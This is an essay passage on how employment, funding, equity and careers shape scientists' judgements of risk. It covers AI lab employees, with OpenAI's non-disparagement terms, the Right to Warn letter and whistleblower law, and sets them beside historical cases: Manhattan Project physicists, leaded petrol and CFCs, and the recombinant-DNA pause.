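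She could also list the weaknesses of her own case, as the business students did. But Stark and Milyavsky report that this failed with practising lawyers predicting the results of their real cases. The researchers who tried it thought deeper investment in the outcome might make people more resistant to it. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) uses the term "moral seduction" in explaining why professionals often don't notice how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

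### Scientists and their employers

Scientists who judge risks for a living also reach different conclusions depending on where they work. *Intuitive Toxicology* (Neil, Malmfors and Slovic) summarises a survey of 170 members of the Society of Toxicology, first published in 1992 by Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic. Toxicologists in industry considered chemicals more benign than those in universities and government did. They were also somewhat more confident in animal tests as a guide to human health, but when a test suggested that a chemical caused cancer, they tended to trust it less than toxicologists elsewhere did.

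Toxicologists in the survey trusted animal tests less when they pointed to cancer, while members of the public trusted them much more. The toxicologists seem to have applied a higher standard of proof to bad news. But animal tests for cancer often use very high doses, and someone who works with a chemical every day may have sound reasons to doubt that the result applies to ordinary exposure. The survey doesn't show which group was closer to the truth.

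Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues repeated the survey in Canada (*Intuitive toxicology II*, 1995) and again found that toxicologists' technical judgements were related to their employer, as well as their gender and general outlook on society.

Judgements of risk also vary with a scientist's field. Richard Barke and Hank Jenkins-Smith surveyed 1,011 scientists and engineers in 1993 for *Politics and scientific expertise*. Life scientists saw greater risks in nuclear energy and nuclear waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. Even after allowing for field, university scientists were more worried than those in private laboratories or federal organisations. A biologist who studies what radiation does to cells and a physicist who studies how to contain it may disagree because each is honestly judging the part of the problem they know.

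None of these surveys shows that a job changes people's beliefs, because people may choose jobs that fit what they already believe. Spamann notes that real lawyers, too, often choose which side to work for. The experiments therefore assigned people to sides. They show that a role can change beliefs within an hour, but not how much of the difference between toxicologists' views arose because their jobs changed their beliefs.

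The mix of opinion in a lab also changes when worried researchers leave. Suppose a lab has 100 researchers and 30 of them are seriously worried about its work. If 20 of the worried ones resign, the worried share falls from 30% to 12.5%, although nobody has changed their mind. A survey of the remaining staff would make the lab look complacent. Conversely, if a lab recruits people because they care about safety, its staff might look more alarmed than the evidence justifies.

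Money can also influence published results without changing what any scientist believes. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017), a Cochrane review, combined 75 studies that compared research on drugs and medical devices by source of funding. Research paid for by manufacturers reported favourable results about 1.27 times as often as other research, and favourable conclusions about 1.34 times as often. The usual measures of scientific quality didn't explain the difference. A company can run a careful trial that compares its drug with a weak competitor, or publish its successful trials sooner than the others. An AI company can similarly get favourable results by choosing which dangers to test for, even if every test is well designed and honestly run.

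### OpenAI's exit terms

Employees' silence is easier to document than their beliefs, because contracts leave a record. Technology companies usually pay staff partly in equity that vests, or gradually becomes the employee's own, over several years. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign, or who broke the agreement, could lose equity that had already vested.

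Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, refused to sign. He said the equity he expected to lose was about 85% of his family's net worth. After the report appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he was embarrassed because he hadn't known about the provision allowing it. Vox then published company documents with Altman's signature that contained such terms. OpenAI dropped the terms and told most former employees it would not hold them to their promises.

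These terms applied to people who were leaving, some of them because they were worried. The terms could limit what the public heard from these people without changing what they thought, but their silence can influence what others believe. Krueger once assumed that AI researchers must have good reasons for not worrying. A new employee who never hears a former colleague criticise the company could easily assume the same.

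In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of frontier labs, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. They wrote that the companies had strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight, and that ordinary whistleblower protections were not enough because these cover illegal conduct, while many of the risks were not yet regulated. They asked the companies to:

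- stop using contracts to prevent criticism about risk, or punishing it by withholding money
- set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation
- let staff discuss risks openly, as long as they protect trade secrets
- not retaliate against anyone who goes public after other channels have failed.

Four of the letter's thirteen signatories still worked at OpenAI, and all four signed anonymously. Bengio, Hinton and Russell endorsed the letter. None of them worked for a frontier lab, and Hinton had left Google partly so he could speak freely.

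### Whistleblower law

Some employees who report AI risks now have legal protection. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, bars developers of the most capable models from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. These employees are protected even if the danger involves no breach of the law, which addresses one of the letter's main complaints. Developers may not use contracts to prevent such reports, and the largest must offer an anonymous internal channel for them. Since August 2026, whistleblower protection in the European Union has also covered reports of breaches of the AI Act.

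The Californian protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents. Lena trains models, so she might not qualify, although the state's older laws would still protect her if she reported a crime. The act protects reports to the authorities and to people inside the company who can deal with the problem, but it doesn't give her a general right to tell a journalist that her employer is being reckless.

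### Shares that employees can sell

Whistleblower laws don't protect researchers from a fall in the value of their own shares. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion worth of stock in a deal that valued the company at $500 billion. A researcher with $5 million in shares would lose $500,000 if a safety problem delayed her model and lowered the share price by 10%, even if nobody threatened her.

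Anthropic began preparing for a stock-market listing in late 2025, according to the Financial Times. A listing can first strengthen this conflict of interest and later weaken it. Before a listing, employees may be able to sell shares only when the company arranges a sale, so most of their wealth can depend on a share price that bad publicity could lower. They usually also have to wait some months after the listing before they can sell, and securities law limits what they can say about the company around the time of the listing. Once the wait is over, Lena could sell her shares and invest in something else, and a warning about her employer would then cost her much less. If she keeps them, she can see their market price every day.

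Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2026 that the company's co-founders had pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. Such a pledge weakens the personal financial motive, but a donor who wants to cure malaria still has a reason to hope that the shares rise in value. She may find it easier to trust her judgement because she knows she isn't being greedy. Other employees give up the money entirely, as Jacob Coxon did when he left Anthropic before his shares had vested.

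### The interests of academics

Many professors also depend on AI companies, even though they have no vested shares to lose. Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla reported in *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021) that, at four leading universities, most computer scientists whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies. Companies also produced nearly 90% of the notable AI models released in 2024, according to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*. A university researcher who wants to study such a model often needs its maker to provide access, computing credits or a collaborator, so she may have to stay on good terms with the company whose model she is testing.

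Relying on company funding doesn't necessarily make an academic less worried about AI's risks. A company may pay for research on the dangers of its own products, and a professor with a permanent post can criticise a sponsor more safely than an employee can. Funding may have more effect on which questions academics study than on how worried they are. If a company offers computing credits for work on making models faster, a professor with students to support may accept them and put off a study of whether the models are safe.

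Academic careers also depend on publishing new results first. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane et al., 2022) examined 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences. Researchers usually justified their work by its performance, novelty and similar technical virtues. About 15% of the papers connected the project to a need in society, and 1% discussed any possible harm. Omitting harms doesn't prove that a researcher avoided thinking about them, especially when reviewers didn't ask for that discussion. But a student who learns from such papers could reasonably conclude that considering the dangers of her work is not part of her job.

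For a long time, AI researchers who raised concerns about extinction could harm their reputations, because many colleagues associated such talk with science fiction. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement on extinction risk from AI, together with Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. After that, researchers at those companies could express much the same concern by quoting their own chief executives.

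The change in reputation protects some kinds of warning more than others. Lena can now tell a conference that advanced AI might threaten humanity, and some critics will even suspect her of advertising how powerful her company's products are. It would be riskier for her to say that her own team skipped a test last month. That claim could delay a release and anger her colleagues, and an outsider could also check it.

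## What did the scientists who built the atomic bomb tell themselves?

Some scientists also kept working on the atomic bomb because they feared for their careers, though this was not the reason they gave most often. Thousands of scientists worked on the Manhattan Project, the secret American-led programme that built the bomb during the Second World War. Many joined because they feared Germany would build one first. By the end of 1944 some knew that it wouldn't, and in May 1945 Germany surrendered, but almost all the scientists kept working. Comparisons with AI researchers often start earlier, in 1933, when few physicists thought such a bomb was possible.

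### Moonshine

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone hoping to get power from the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". According to Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1*, he stressed that he was referring to the means and knowledge of the time, and Niels Bohr and Albert Einstein agreed with him. His view was reasonable, because the experiments of the time used far more energy than they released. Physicists were splitting atoms by firing protons at them, but most of the protons missed because protons and nuclei are both positively charged and repel each other.

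Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled from Berlin, read about the speech in a London newspaper. He recalled in *Reminiscences* (1968) that he was crossing Southampton Row when he saw a way round the problem. A neutron has no charge, so a nucleus doesn't repel it. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, those two could release four, then eight, and after 80 doublings there would be more than a trillion trillion.

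Dafoe and Russell use the story to warn against calling a technology impossible, and they say Szilard had the idea less than 24 hours after the speech. But the historian Lisa Jardine (2013) points out in *The man who dreamed of the atom bomb* that Szilard told the story in two ways, and she prefers the version in which he thought about the problem for weeks.

Szilard also didn't know of any element that would behave as he needed. He first suspected beryllium, partly because physicists had published a wrong figure for the mass of helium, and later he suspected indium. He had patented the chain reaction and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, because he had read a novel by H. G. Wells about a war with atomic bombs. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent, since he couldn't make the process work. A few weeks later he heard that German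 chemists had split uranium with neutrons, and he cancelled his letter.

So Rutherford's remark, with its qualification, remained true for more than five years. People remember it because it eventually looked foolish, and have forgotten many equally confident dismissals that turned out to be right. Nothing suggests that he found the idea of atomic energy unwelcome. He seems to have made an honest mistake about the future that most of the best physicists of his time shared.

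### Caution at ten per cent

In early 1939 Szilard worried that uranium might release neutrons when it split and that German physicists would notice. He wanted his colleagues to keep any such result secret. Isidor Rabi, a physicist at Columbia University, took this message to Enrico Fermi, who answered "Nuts!" When Rabi and Szilard went to ask what he meant, Fermi said there was only a remote possibility of a chain reaction, perhaps 10%. Rabi replied that 10% wasn't remote if it meant they might die of it.

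Szilard thought he and Fermi disagreed about what it meant to be conservative. To Fermi it meant playing down the possibility that the chain reaction would work, while to Szilard it meant assuming that it would and taking every precaution. Bengio, who credits Allan Dafoe with the point, uses the episode to distinguish caution in scientific inquiry from caution in making decisions.

Fermi's caution suits a scientist reporting what is known. If physicists announced every idea with a 10% chance of being right, nine out of ten announcements would be wrong, and people would soon stop listening. Someone deciding what to do also has to consider the stakes, so Szilard could have accepted Fermi's figure and still wanted to keep the result secret. Suppose that secrecy does 1 unit of harm but prevents 100 units if the chain reaction works. At a probability of 10%, it prevents 0.1 × 100 = 10 units on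 average, so it is worthwhile, as it would be at any probability above 1%.

An AI researcher who says that nobody has shown that people will lose control of AI may be right by Fermi's standard, but that doesn't excuse her from taking precautions. Someone who does take precautions against a danger still shouldn't tell the public that it is certain.

Fermi set up his own experiment to look for neutrons from uranium fission, so he was not avoiding information. Szilard borrowed $2,000 to rent a gram of radium, and on 3 March 1939 he and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons in a single afternoon. Fermi then borrowed their neutron source and did the same. AI researchers have no comparably quick test for loss of control.

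The scientists kept arguing about secrecy. Fermi agreed to hold back his results if the majority wanted him to, but changed his mind when a French group published theirs.

*When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the If Anyone Builds It website run by campaigners against advanced AI, retells the exchange about 10%. But Szilard's kind of caution doesn't settle which precaution to take. As a precaution against a German bomb, he helped write the letter that Einstein signed in August 1939, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build atomic bombs. The letter helped start the American project. Germany never built a bomb, and by 1945 Szilard was trying to prevent the use of the American one.

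### Why Rotblat left and others stayed

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, in early 1944. His memoir, *Leaving the bomb project* (Rotblat, 1985), describes how he had justified the work to himself, in a passage quoted by a blog post, *leaving manhatten project* (Miller, 2005). He "convinced" himself that the Allies needed the bomb only to deter Germany from using one, and he never imagined that they should drop it, even on the Germans.

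That March, General Leslie Groves, the army officer in charge of the project, said over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was shocked, because Soviet soldiers were dying in their thousands fighting Germany, but he stayed. In an account quoted in *Joseph Rotblat*, a study of his life, he said he was very unhappy but couldn't be sure that the Germans wouldn't find a shortcut. When he learned late that year that the Germans had given up, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. In *Retrospective*, an obituary in Science, Holdren called him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds.

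Others had also joined mainly because of Germany, and Rotblat wondered why they stayed. From conversations then and later, he gathered these reasons:

- Most often, they were curious. They wanted to see whether their calculations were right, and thought they should join the debate about using the bomb only after the test.
- Some would wait even longer, because they accepted that the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Once there was peace, they would help to make sure that nobody used it again.
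- Some agreed that the project should have stopped but were afraid that saying so would harm their careers.

These were the scientists with a social conscience, whom Rotblat considered a minority. He thought most of the others had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let someone else decide how to use it. That is only his impression, and after he asked to leave, security officers forbade him to discuss his reasons with anyone.

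The scientists who waited for the test had little time left afterwards, because it took place on 16 July 1945 and the United States dropped a bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August. They meant to postpone their decision by a few months, but by the time they were ready to discuss it, it was almost too late. The hope of ending the war, by contrast, was a new reason, which somebody could have weighed honestly and found sufficient. The people who feared for their careers had faced the question, at least in private, and answered it as Rotblat did.

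Rotblat wrote his memoir 40 years later, having spent most of that time campaigning against nuclear weapons. His biographer, Andrew Brown, calls the memoir "moralistic" in *The physicist who fought war and cancer* (2025), and says the circumstances of Rotblat's departure were far more complicated, though "no less noble". Rotblat wrote that security officers had a file accusing him of being a spy, which he says he easily refuted. They let him leave on condition that he gave a personal reason, his worry about his wife, who was still in Poland. He didn't claim to be immune to the pressures he described, and wrote that he couldn't guarantee he would behave differently another time.

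### Wilson's meeting

Robert Wilson, a pacifist before the war, ran the group in which Rotblat worked. In the Nuclear Museum's *Robert R. Wilson's Interview*, recorded in 1982, he recalled putting up notices in early 1945 for a meeting on the "Impact of the Gadget", as people at Los Alamos called the bomb. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, warned him that the meeting would get him into trouble with army security. Wilson held it anyway, and Oppenheimer came and dominated the discussion.

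About twenty people debated why they were still building a bomb when the war in Europe was almost won. Oppenheimer reminded them that delegates would meet in San Francisco on 25 April to found the United Nations. If the delegates didn't know such a weapon was possible, they would plan a peace that didn't account for it. The scientists also suspected that the army would try to keep the bomb secret after the war unless somebody demonstrated it. They agreed to go on and build it, and Wilson said they "came to the rationalization".

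The argument had some merit. The scientists thought that if they could make a bomb, anybody could, and a secret American weapon might well have made the peace more dangerous. But the delegates signed the United Nations Charter on 26 June, three weeks before the test. The scientists' main reason for hurrying no longer applied, and Wilson doesn't mention anybody calling another meeting. When one reason for a project lapses and people carry on unchanged for another, it is fair to suspect that neither reason kept them working.

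Wilson had also tried to talk to Oppenheimer privately about the morality of what they were doing. Oppenheimer seemed very uncomfortable and changed the subject to some practical problem. Avoidance is one possible explanation, but Wilson could think of others. Oppenheimer may have feared that somebody was listening, or may not have wanted to risk his appointment by discussing such things with a junior colleague.

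### Feynman stops thinking

Richard Feynman was a graduate student at Princeton when Wilson invited him to join the project. In *Los Alamos From Below*, Feynman says that he refused and went back to his thesis "for about three minutes". Then he thought about Hitler getting the bomb first, and by four o'clock that afternoon he had a desk and was doing calculations.

In a BBC interview broadcast in 1981, Richard Feynman said it never occurred to him to reconsider his work on the bomb when Germany was defeated. He thought he had acted immorally in forgetting why he had started. In an account on the quotation site Quotewise, he describes sitting on a jeep at Los Alamos just after the test, beating drums, and finding Robert Wilson moping about the terrible thing they had made. Feynman protested that Wilson had got them all into it. Feynman explained that they had started for a good reason, but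 that hard work towards a goal is a pleasure, and "you stop thinking, you know; you just stop".

Feynman seems to have told the story consistently. On Web of Stories, a colleague from the computer company Thinking Machines remembers him saying that he and the other scientists were so absorbed in the technical wonder of the work that they hardly noticed when their original reason for doing it ended. The colleague also says Feynman wanted to organise the company like Los Alamos, which he still regarded as a model of how to work.

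Bengio says he couldn't face a painful thought, whereas Feynman says the thought didn't occur to him because he was busy and enjoying himself. Perhaps Feynman was avoiding it without noticing, but his explanation doesn't require that, since people don't usually keep reconsidering a decision they made for a good reason.

### Protest in Chicago

Szilard worked at the University of Chicago laboratory that developed the reactors that made plutonium for the bomb. In the spring of 1945, with Germany losing, he began to question the purpose of the work. He wrote a memorandum to Roosevelt, who died before Szilard could deliver it. President Truman's staff sent him to James Byrnes, who was about to become secretary of state. According to Szilard, Byrnes asked how Congress could be expected to fund more atomic research if it saw no results for the $2 billion already spent. Byrnes also thought the bomb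 might make Russia more manageable. Szilard feared it would start an arms race.

The army objected to the visit, and Arthur Compton, who led the Chicago project, set up a committee under the physicist James Franck to discuss how to use the bomb. The Franck Report of June 1945 advised against a direct attack on Japan and favored a demonstration that would convince the Japanese without mass slaughter. Decades later, one committee member, the chemist Glenn Seaborg, still defended the decision to build the bomb. He told the Academy of Achievement that young critics hadn't lived through the terrifying time when the Allies thought they were losing the race to Hitler.

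Franck's committee argued mostly about consequences. Szilard wanted scientists to object on moral grounds, so he wrote a petition asking Truman not to use atomic bombs in the present phase of the war. Fifty-nine people signed the version of 3 July. By his account, all the leading physicists in the Chicago project supported this version, but the chemists he spoke to refused to, because they thought the only question was whether the bomb would save more lives than it took. He then softened the petition, asking Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and refused them, and 70 people signed. The petition never reached Truman. Groves kept it until 1 August, when the president was abroad, and an official later decided there was no point in sending it on.

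On 12 July Farrington Daniels, the laboratory's director, asked 150 Chicago scientists how the United States should use the bomb. He and Compton published the results in 1948:

| Preferred course | Scientists | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use it in whatever way would bring surrender soonest with fewest American casualties | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then another chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
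| Demonstrate it in the United States to Japanese observers, then offer another chance to surrender | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate it publicly but don't use it as a weapon | 16 | 11% |
| Keep it secret and don't use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

More than four in five of the 150 scientists wanted some kind of demonstration first. But the most popular answer, a "military demonstration in Japan", was ambiguous because it could have meant bombing a naval base. Only 19 ruled out using the weapon in the war altogether. Daniels didn't ask whether they should have built the bomb.

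### Why Chicago more than Los Alamos?

By 1945 the Chicago scientists had done most of their work for the bomb, while those at Los Alamos were rushing to finish theirs. Szilard and his colleagues in Chicago had more time to think, and they could protest without abandoning unfinished work. This fits what Feynman said about himself. The Chicago scientists hadn't organised a protest while they were building reactors, although they had less reason to then because Germany was still fighting.

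The two laboratories differed in other ways. Chicago had Szilard, who was exceptionally persistent, and Franck, a respected Nobel laureate. At Los Alamos, the most admired man argued for carrying on. San Diego Reader's *Scientists look back on the bomb 40 years later* quotes a suggestion that refugees from the Nazis "began to get cold feet" once Germany had surrendered. That can't explain much of the difference, because Los Alamos was full of refugees too, among them Hans Bethe and Edward Teller. Spare time doesn't fully explain it either, because hardly any of Chicago's chemists signed, though they worked in the same laboratory as the physicists.

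Some scientists at Los Alamos did speak up. Lilli Hornig, a young chemist there, told the Nuclear Museum that she signed a petition for a demonstration of the bomb. Wilson visited Chicago about once a month and talked about the idea in both places. Nobody polled the scientists at Los Alamos as was done in Chicago, so they may have had similar opinions to the Chicago scientists and done less about them.

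### "Technically sweet"

Oppenheimer made his best-known remark about scientific temptation in 1954, at an Atomic Energy Commission hearing on whether to revoke his security clearance. Part of the case against him was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb. In 1949 he had chaired a committee that advised against a crash programme to build it, partly on moral grounds. The design available then looked clumsy and might not have worked. In 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a much better one, and opposition among the advisers faded.

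Oppenheimer said that when you see something "technically sweet", you go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only once it has worked. He was explaining why his view of the hydrogen bomb had changed after he first advised against it, but he added that it had been the same with the atomic bomb.

He was also defending himself. He had been accused of obstructing the hydrogen bomb, so he had good reason to stress that his objections had depended on the design being poor. Still, his account is close to the reason Rotblat heard most often, that the debate could wait until after the test.

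### How far the comparison with AI goes

The physicists knew they were making a weapon. In these accounts, the closest any of them came to playing it down was Oppenheimer's remark, as Szilard recalled it about fifteen years later, that the bomb would make a very big bang but had no military significance. Otherwise they accepted what it could do and either found reasons to go on or stopped thinking about their reasons.

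An AI researcher is usually trying to make something useful. Any catastrophe would be an accident or somebody else's crime, and she can reasonably doubt that it will happen. She can therefore underestimate the danger much more easily than the physicists could. Bengio's claim that he believed what he needed to believe has no close parallel at Los Alamos, so the physicists' history does little to support it.

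The bomb scientists' experience is more relevant to people who accept that AI is dangerous but have a reason to build it anyway, such as the fear that somebody worse will build it first. That reason may be good when they start but later stop applying. Rotblat's reason depended on Germany trying to build a bomb, and he noticed when Germany gave up. Feynman started with much the same reason but didn't notice when it stopped applying.

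Lena could copy Rotblat by writing down why she took the job and what would make that reason no longer apply. If she joined because she thought her lab was more careful than its rivals, she might write that she would reconsider if the lab released a model before finishing its safety tests. She would still have to reread the note later, and few of her reasons would end as clearly as Rotblat's did when the German bomb project ended.

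Leaving is also easier for her than it was for Rotblat. He had to invent a personal reason for going, and security officers suspected him of planning to parachute into Poland with the secrets of the bomb. He waited 40 years to explain publicly why he had left, while several AI researchers, including Hinton and Daniel Kokotajlo, have left their companies and explained why in public.

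## When have chemists and biologists faced the risks of their work, and when not?

Unlike the physicists at Los Alamos, chemists and biologists usually set out to make something useful, and may learn only later that it can do harm. Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, developed two of the most damaging products of the twentieth century, leaded petrol and the refrigerants called CFCs. Scientists warned him about leaded petrol before it went on sale, but nobody suspected that CFCs were harmful until thirty years after his death.

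### Midgley washes his hands

In December 1921 Midgley's team found that a few grams of tetraethyl lead in a gallon of petrol stopped engine knock, which had kept engineers from building more efficient engines. Lead was a well-known poison, and objections reached the company within a year. *Ethyl* (Kovarik, 2005) reports that a chemist who had worked with the additive for years called it "a creeping and malicious poison". When the US Surgeon General asked about the effects on public health, Midgley answered that the company had considered the question seriously, although "no actual experimental data has been taken". *A 'Gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz) reports that the company was still confident that the average street would contain too little lead to detect. Midgley soon calculated that the additive could earn about $36 million a year.

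Midgley knew what the undiluted additive did to people. He had spent several months in Florida recovering from lead poisoning, according to the BBC's *Why did we use leaded petrol for so long?* He had also described the symptoms in a talk to other chemists. According to a newspaper account cited in *The Ethyl conflict & the media* (Kovarik, 1994), he said that dipping a finger in the additive caused sleeplessness and loss of appetite, and that larger amounts caused hallucinations of persecution.

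In late October 1924, five workers died within days at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey that made the additive. Some had become so violent that they had to wear straitjackets. According to Rosner and Markowitz, another 35 of the 49 men in the plant became seriously ill. On 30 October Midgley met the press, poured a clear liquid over his hands and held a bottle of it under his nose for about a minute. He blamed the workers for not following instructions. When reporters asked, he admitted that two men had died at the Dayton plant and that more than 50 had been under observation, but he didn't say that he had been among those under observation.

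Kovarik suggests that the liquid may have been harmless glycerine, though he offers no direct evidence. Midgley repeated the demonstration the following May for a reporter from The World (*Says Best Proof of Ethyl Gas Lies in Record of Use*, 1925). He explained that his plant dismissed any worker who spilled the additive on himself. Minutes later, an attendant brought what the reporter took to be the pure additive, and Midgley washed his hands in it and said, "I'm not taking any chance whatever." He also said that exhaust from leaded petrol posed no danger to the public, and then that the company had never tested the exhaust's effects in the streets.

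*Making Sense of the Death Race*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, lists Midgley among scientists who deluded themselves that something dangerous was safe. This is plausible for what he said about the streets, since he held a convenient belief without data and went ahead without collecting any. It is less plausible for what he said about the liquid, which had already made him ill. He may have believed that a brief exposure was harmless, which is all he strictly claimed in 1924, and let the reporters conclude more.

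He also seems to have misled people about the alternatives. In April 1925 he told chemists that tetraethyl lead was the only material available that could do the job. He could hardly have forgotten about alcohol, because in October 1921 he had driven to an engineers' meeting on petrol containing 30% alcohol and praised its "tremendous advantages", according to *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead*. He could have argued honestly that lead was more practical, since his colleagues had worked out that replacing all American petrol with alcohol would use up nearly half the country's food crops, though a blend would have needed much less.

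### Kehoe's burden of proof

The Surgeon General held a conference on leaded petrol in May 1925, while the company had suspended sales. Robert Kehoe, a physiologist whom General Motors had hired a year earlier to study the hazards at its plant, defended the company. The US Public Health Service's verbatim *Proceedings of a Conference to Determine Whether or Not There Is a Public Health Question* (1925) records his promise that the company would stop selling leaded petrol "from that moment" if anyone showed an actual danger to the public. But he said nobody should discard such a useful material "on the basis of opinions".

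Joseph Aub of Harvard, by contrast, thought somebody should prove that lead from petrol was not poisonous before the country treated all its petrol with it. He estimated that doing so would scatter 50,000 tons of lead over the United States every year.

One of the critics, Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist who had turned down an offer to study the additive for General Motors, estimated how much lead people would breathe in. He had measured about one part of carbon monoxide in 10,000 in the air of busy streets. A man who breathes 4,000 to 5,000 litres of that air in ten hours inhales a little under half a litre of carbon monoxide. Henderson calculated that if all cars burned leaded petrol, the man would also inhale about half a milligram of lead. He cited an estimate that one milligram a day would almost certainly cause poisoning eventually. His figure was rough, and he admitted that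 some of the lead would stay in the car, but it was still a reason to measure the air before selling more leaded petrol.

Much of the evidence on the other side came from a US Bureau of Mines study that General Motors paid for. Rosner and Markowitz found that the contract eventually gave the company selling the additive the right to approve the results before publication. They also found that Emery Hayhurst, a respected state health official who defended the petrol in an unsigned editorial in a public health journal, was a paid consultant to that company.

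In January 1926 a committee of experts reported that there were "no good grounds" for a ban on leaded gasoline at present. It warned that longer exposure might reveal chronic disease and that the investigation must continue, but the Public Health Service would not pay for it. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (Nriagu, 1998) describes how the Service left the research to the industry, as Kehoe had advised. The industry built Kehoe a laboratory and paid all of his salary except one dollar a year, which came from his university. According to the European Environment Agency, there was virtually no independent research for several decades.

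Enrico Fermi had recommended caution in announcing a discovery, and Kehoe applied the same kind of caution to a decision. Kehoe's rule was also flawed in practice, because lead accumulates slowly in the body, so proof of harm to the public could come only after many years of sales, and the people looking for that proof worked for the seller. The company would keep profiting until somebody proved harm, whether or not the danger was real.

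Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, calls Kehoe the industry's "designated spokesman". But Kehoe studied the subject for forty years, so he can't have avoided it. He found lead in people who had never worked with it, and his main mistake was to conclude that this was normal and that the body had always coped with such amounts. Aub had objected at the conference that he found no lead in the excretions of normal people when he used better methods.

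The geochemist Clair Patterson settled the matter by accident when he was trying to measure the age of the Earth and found lead contaminating everything in his laboratory, including his own hair. In 1965 he wrote that the air of the northern hemisphere contained about 1,000 times the natural amount of lead. This meant that Kehoe had compared people exposed to a lot of lead with people exposed to somewhat less. When a journal asked Kehoe to review Patterson's paper, he called Patterson "woefully ignorant" but recommended publishing it so that others could refute it. If Kehoe had secretly feared that Patterson was right, he would more likely have tried to stop the paper.

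Kehoe was probably sincere, like the toxicologists in industry who said in surveys that chemicals were fairly benign. His sincerity may have made him more useful to the industry than a liar would have been. Patterson lost research funding over his claims, and the United States did not fully ban leaded petrol for road vehicles until 1996.

### The refrigerant nobody suspected

Midgley's group developed chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, in 1928. Refrigerators at the time used gases that could poison people or catch fire. CFCs did neither, and Martel's *Thomas Midgley, Jr* credits them with making refrigeration safe enough to spread around the world. In 1930 Midgley inhaled some in front of an audience of chemists and used it to blow out a candle. The demonstration was much like the one he gave with the lead additive, but this time it correctly suggested that the gas would not poison people or catch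 fire.

He died in 1944. As late as 1973, James Lovelock, the British scientist who first measured CFCs in the open atmosphere, wrote with colleagues that the compounds posed "no conceivable hazard". The following year, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that sunlight breaks CFCs down high in the atmosphere and releases chlorine. Ozone protects living things from ultraviolet light. Chlorine destroys ozone without being used up, so a single atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules.

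The makers of CFCs didn't know about the risk to the ozone layer before 1974, so they weren't avoiding it. They had asked whether the gases would poison people or burn, and had correctly concluded that they would not. Perhaps somebody should have asked where such stable gases would end up, but the chemistry that explained why this mattered was only a few years old when Molina and Rowland used it in 1974.

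After 1974 the manufacturers could no longer claim that they didn't know about the risk. DuPont, the largest of them, told Congress that it would stop production if credible evidence showed a threat to health. Like Kehoe's promise, this left others to prove harm. The company had some reason to call the evidence uncertain. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1979 that CFCs would eventually destroy about 16% of the ozone layer, but by 1984 it had reduced its estimate to between 2% and 4%. Then in 1985 British scientists reported a huge seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, which no model had predicted.

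In early March 1988, DuPont's chairman told US senators that the science did not justify dramatic cuts in CFCs. Later that month, after a panel of scientists reported ozone loss over the northern hemisphere too, the company announced that it would stop making them, keeping a promise it had made fourteen years earlier. By then governments had agreed to limit production, CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, and the company was well placed to sell replacements. Better evidence may have changed its managers' minds, but stopping would also cost the company much less than before.

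### The biologists' pause

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, making recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In 1971 another biologist phoned to tell him this was dangerous. Berg thought the fear was exaggerated, but after asking colleagues about it he couldn't rule out the danger, so he postponed the experiment.

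In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments until they understood the risks better. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer signed the letter, though they had invented the most important technique and had more to gain than most from using it freely.

About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed that most of the experiments could go ahead with precautions that matched the estimated danger. They wanted riskier work done in more secure laboratories, with bacteria too weak to survive outside. They advised against a few experiments altogether. Some participants opposed any rules, among them James Watson, who had signed the letter. On the last evening, lawyers warned the scientists that they might be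 liable if somebody fell ill.

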